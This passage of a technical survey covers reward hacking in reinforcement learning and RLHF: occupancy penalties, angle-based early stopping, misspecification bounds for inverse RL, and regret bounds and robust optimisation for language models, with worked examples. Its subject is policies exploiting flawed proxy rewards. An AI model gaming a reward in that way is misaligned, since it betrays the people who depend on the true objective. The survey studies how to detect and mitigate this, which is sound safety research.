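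In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalised differences in occupancy instead of action probabilities, since a few different actions can take an agent to very different states. They trained a network to estimate the divergence. Occupancy penalties led to more true reward than action penalties in all their environments, and χ² was less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty.

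Their method still optimises one given proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimises against the worst case over all *r*-correlated rewards and reports consistently better worst-case returns than the earlier method. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the worst-case reward also shows which weights the policy is most vulnerable to.

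### When to stop optimising

If we know the environment, we can use the angle between two rewards to bound regret without a data distribution. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this angle after removing the parts of each reward that don't affect the policy ordering, which makes it a STARC distance. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They tested the law on grids, trees and random environments, with 30,400 combinations of settings and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased.

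The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid, Ω. While a policy's occupancy measure is inside Ω, it can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When it reaches a side of Ω, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy, and the policy's next step is at an angle φ from the proxy. The step is then at most φ + θ from the true reward, so it can't lower the true reward if φ + θ is at most 90°. This is the same as requiring that

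(gain in proxy value)/(length of the step) ≥ sin θ × (length of the proxy reward).

The rule is to stop at the first step that fails this test. Under steepest ascent, the gain per unit of movement never rises, so later steps would fail too.

For instance, suppose a developer starts with a policy that gives *a*, *b* and *c* a third of the time each and optimises it for Model 1, which is at an angle of 10.4° from the truth. The policy first moves away from *c* until it gives *a* 47% of the time and *b* 53%, which raises the true value from 0.63 to 0.95. The policy then turns towards *b*, which Model 1 wrongly prefers to *a*. The proxy gain per unit of movement is now 0.07, below the threshold of 0.14, so the developer stops. Continuing would lower the true value to 0.90.

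The rule can also stop training too early. Model 3 ranks the answers correctly but undervalues *b*, and its angle is 8.7°. Given the exact angle, the rule allows training to continue until the policy always gives *a*. If the developer knows only that the angle is at most 15°, the rule stops training at a mixture of *a* and *b* worth 0.96, although continuing would have been safe.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues also bound the loss from stopping. For rewards scaled to length 1, the loss is at most the longest distance across Ω minus cos θ times the distance the policy has moved. This bound can be loose. For Model 1, it allows a loss of 79% of the range, but the actual loss is 5%.

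The rule doesn't include a data distribution, so it has no explicit coverage condition. Instead, the angle must account for every transition the agent could make, including those without data. Given θ, we can compute the threshold in a small environment, but in a larger one we have to estimate occupancy measures from samples. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

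Karwowski and colleagues suggest that we might get a bound on the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data. This is hard for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's behaviour. The algorithm needs a behavioural model of how preferences lead to actions. One common model assumes that people act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the probability of someone choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's long-run value.

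Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study what happens when an algorithm assumes that people behave according to a model *f* but their behaviour follows a different model *g*. Skalse and Abate call *f* ε-robust to this mistake if every reward that explains the behaviour under *f* is within ε of the true reward, measured by a standard STARC distance. Their definition also requires *f* to be able to explain any behaviour that *g* produces, and the error to be at most ε when *f* is the correct model.

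In almost every environment, the optimality model fails this last requirement when ε is small enough, so it has no robustness at those values of ε. If a user always picks *a*, then under this model the choices are consistent with both the true utilities (1, 0.9, 0) and Model 2's scores (1, 0, 0.9), which are 0.82 apart.

Boltzmann rationality does better in one respect. The algorithm can assume the wrong amount of randomness and still infer the right policy ordering, because the mistake only rescales the reward. But small errors in the observed behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For example, someone with utilities of 0.501, 0.5009 and 0.5 for *a*, *b* and *c* chooses almost at random. Reversing all these preferences changes each choice probability by less than 0.05 percentage points, but moves the reward by the maximum distance of 1.

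Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this problem, even if we fix the overall size of the reward, because potential shaping can make up most of that size. The result seems less worrying for an almost indifferent person, who has little to lose on their own scale. STARC measures loss relative to the range, so it treats small and large stakes alike.

A slightly wrong discount factor is also enough to destroy the guarantee. Suppose the algorithm assumes γ = 0.9 when the person's discount factor is 0.91. Shaping built for γ = 0.9 leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the algorithm could infer a reward with a large potential added on one square of a maze, or one with the same potential subtracted. At γ = 0.91 the shaping no longer cancels, and if the potential is large enough, the two rewards are almost exact opposites, at a distance close to 1. By the triangle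 inequality, the true reward must then be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

Skalse and Abate prove that no error bound below 0.5 is possible for any mistake in the discount factor, however small, unless actions have no effect on the next state. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. The same is true of any mistake in the transition probabilities. The discount result applies to all behavioural models that ignore shaping of the reward, and the transition result applies to all those that ignore successor redistribution. The optimal and Boltzmann models ignore both.

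More data wouldn't help, because the analysis already assumes that the algorithm sees the person's exact policy in every state. The explicit threshold of 0.5 is a limit on what anyone can guarantee, not an estimate of the typical error. An algorithm that prefers simple rewards would be unlikely to infer a huge potential on one square. For this reason, Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards, though the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

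### Bounds for language models

For language models, the natural measure of error is the root-mean-square difference in scores on the reference model's answers. Lee and colleagues subtract each prompt's average from the error first, and show that a bound on what remains implies a bound on regret, given enough coverage. If the policy always picks the top-scoring answer, a standard argument gives

regret ≤ (centred error) × (√*k* + √*k*\*),

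where *k* and *k*\* are the largest factors by which this policy and the truly best one raise the probability of any answer. In the example with *d*, the centred error is 0.02, *k* is 10,000 and *k*\* is 10. The bound is about 2.06, but no policy can lose more than 1.

Lee and colleagues also bound the centred error in terms of the amount of training data, with explicit constants. Suppose a developer chooses among a million candidate reward models with scores between −2 and 2, one of which is correct up to a constant for each prompt. To guarantee an error of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence when training on differences in reward, the bound requires more than three million prompts, however many answers each prompt has. The developer may need far fewer in practice. Even with the guarantee, the reward model could still score *d* too high.

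With a KL penalty, the policy can't raise an answer's probability without limit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this to bound the true reward lost by training on a flawed reward model instead of the true reward:

loss ≤ *C* × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root-mean-square error),

with both quantities measured on the untrained model's answers. This is a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the loss is at most a fixed multiple of the error. It requires both rewards to be bounded but has no separate coverage condition, because the penalty limits how much the policy can change. If scores range from 0 to 2 and β = 0.1, however, that limit is a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

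The theorem guarantees that a finite *C* exists for each β but gives no formula for it. The example with *d* gives an idea of its size. Training on the true reward with β = 0.1 gives a value of 0.95, and training on the flawed reward gives 0.08. For the bound to hold, *C* must be at least 95. If we halve β and make *d* a one-in-100-million answer, *C* must be at least 10,000. The bound shows that the loss disappears as the error goes to zero, but a developer can't use it to certify a particular reward model.

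The same paper gives a formula that is easier to use. The change in true reward from training equals the covariance, over the untrained model's answers, between the true reward and exp(*r*/β) divided by its average. A developer with a trusted judge to stand in for the true reward can therefore forecast the change before training. In tests that used the same reward model for training and evaluation, fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were typically enough, though small values of β needed more. The forecast can still be wrong if the sample misses rare answers. In the running example, a sample without *d* would forecast a rise of about 0.58, but the true reward falls by 0.29.

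Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging *n* reward models shrinks the expected loss in proportion to 1/√*n*. This assumes that the models' errors cancel on average. If every model overrates *d*, as might happen when they share a base model, averaging them doesn't remove that error.

### Preparing for every nearby reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose a policy that does reasonably well under all rewards near the learned one. They start with a Wasserstein ball, the set of probability distributions over rewards within a distance δ of the learned reward. A policy's value depends only on the average reward, so for each prompt they only need to consider lists of true scores whose absolute differences from the learned scores add up to at most δ.

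For a policy π and learned scores *r*, the worst-case regret over this set is

δ + max [*r*(*y*) − δπ(*y*)] − (average of *r* under π),

where the maximum is over all answers *y*. The worst case raises the score of one answer that already scores well but that the policy rarely gives. The best policy therefore spreads some probability over the strongest competitors and gives the rest to the top-scoring answer. For Model 1, whose score differences from the truth add up to 0.2, this means giving *b* 75% of the time and *a* 25%. The regret is 0.075, compared with 0.1 for always giving *b*.

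An older approach maximises the worst-case value instead. It can be too cautious, because it may spread probability over answers without regard to how they rank. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the reward model ranks all answers correctly, minimising worst-case regret gives at least as much true reward as this older approach. They also trained a half-billion-parameter model, using a separate reward model in place of the true reward. The average score improved by up to 1.43 with their method, 1.27 with ordinary GRPO and 0.79 with worst-case value maximisation.

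The example with *d* breaks the assumption of a correct ranking, and the results are very different. Counting all errors equally also ignores coverage, since an error on *d* counts as much as an equal error on *c*, which the untrained model gives thousands of times as often. Wang, Liu and Blanchet analyse a second set of rewards that weights each error by how often the answer occurs in the data. The table compares policies for the flawed reward model. Methods that need the size of its error use the exact value, and there is no limit on how far the policy may move.

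| Method | Chance of *d* | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 91% | 0.08 |
| Highest lower bound with χ² | 2% | 0.98 |
| Worst-case regret, errors counted equally | 95% | 0.05 |
| Worst-case regret, errors weighted by coverage | 75% | 0.25 |
| Worst-case value, errors weighted by coverage | 0.1% | 0.999 |

Minimising worst-case regret fails here because *d* might be the best answer, and a policy that avoided it would then have high regret. Maximising worst-case value avoids *d* because the data contain so little information about it. With weighted errors, the regret bound for maximising worst-case value is twice the average error times the largest factor by which the truly best policy raises any answer's probability, or 2 × 0.0002 × 10 = 0.004. The bound for minimising worst-case regret also depends on other policies that might be best, such as always giving *d*.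 This bound is 4, which is four times the largest possible loss.

A developer who mainly fears a rare but terrible answer should therefore prefer worst-case value with coverage weights, at least if the data cover good answers well. Worst-case regret makes more sense when the reward model's ranking is reliable and being too cautious would lose a lot of value.

Either way, the guarantee requires an upper limit on the error, which nobody can compute without the true reward. In their experiments, Wang, Liu and Blanchet estimated this limit by scoring a small set of answers with both the training reward model and the stronger one, then raised it as the policy moved away from its starting point. Their practical algorithm also approximates the worst case from a few sampled answers, so the exact formulas no longer guarantee a bound on its regret. With every method they tested, the policy could still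 lose true reward after moving too far. The scores above are each method's peak, which the developer could find only with the stronger reward model.
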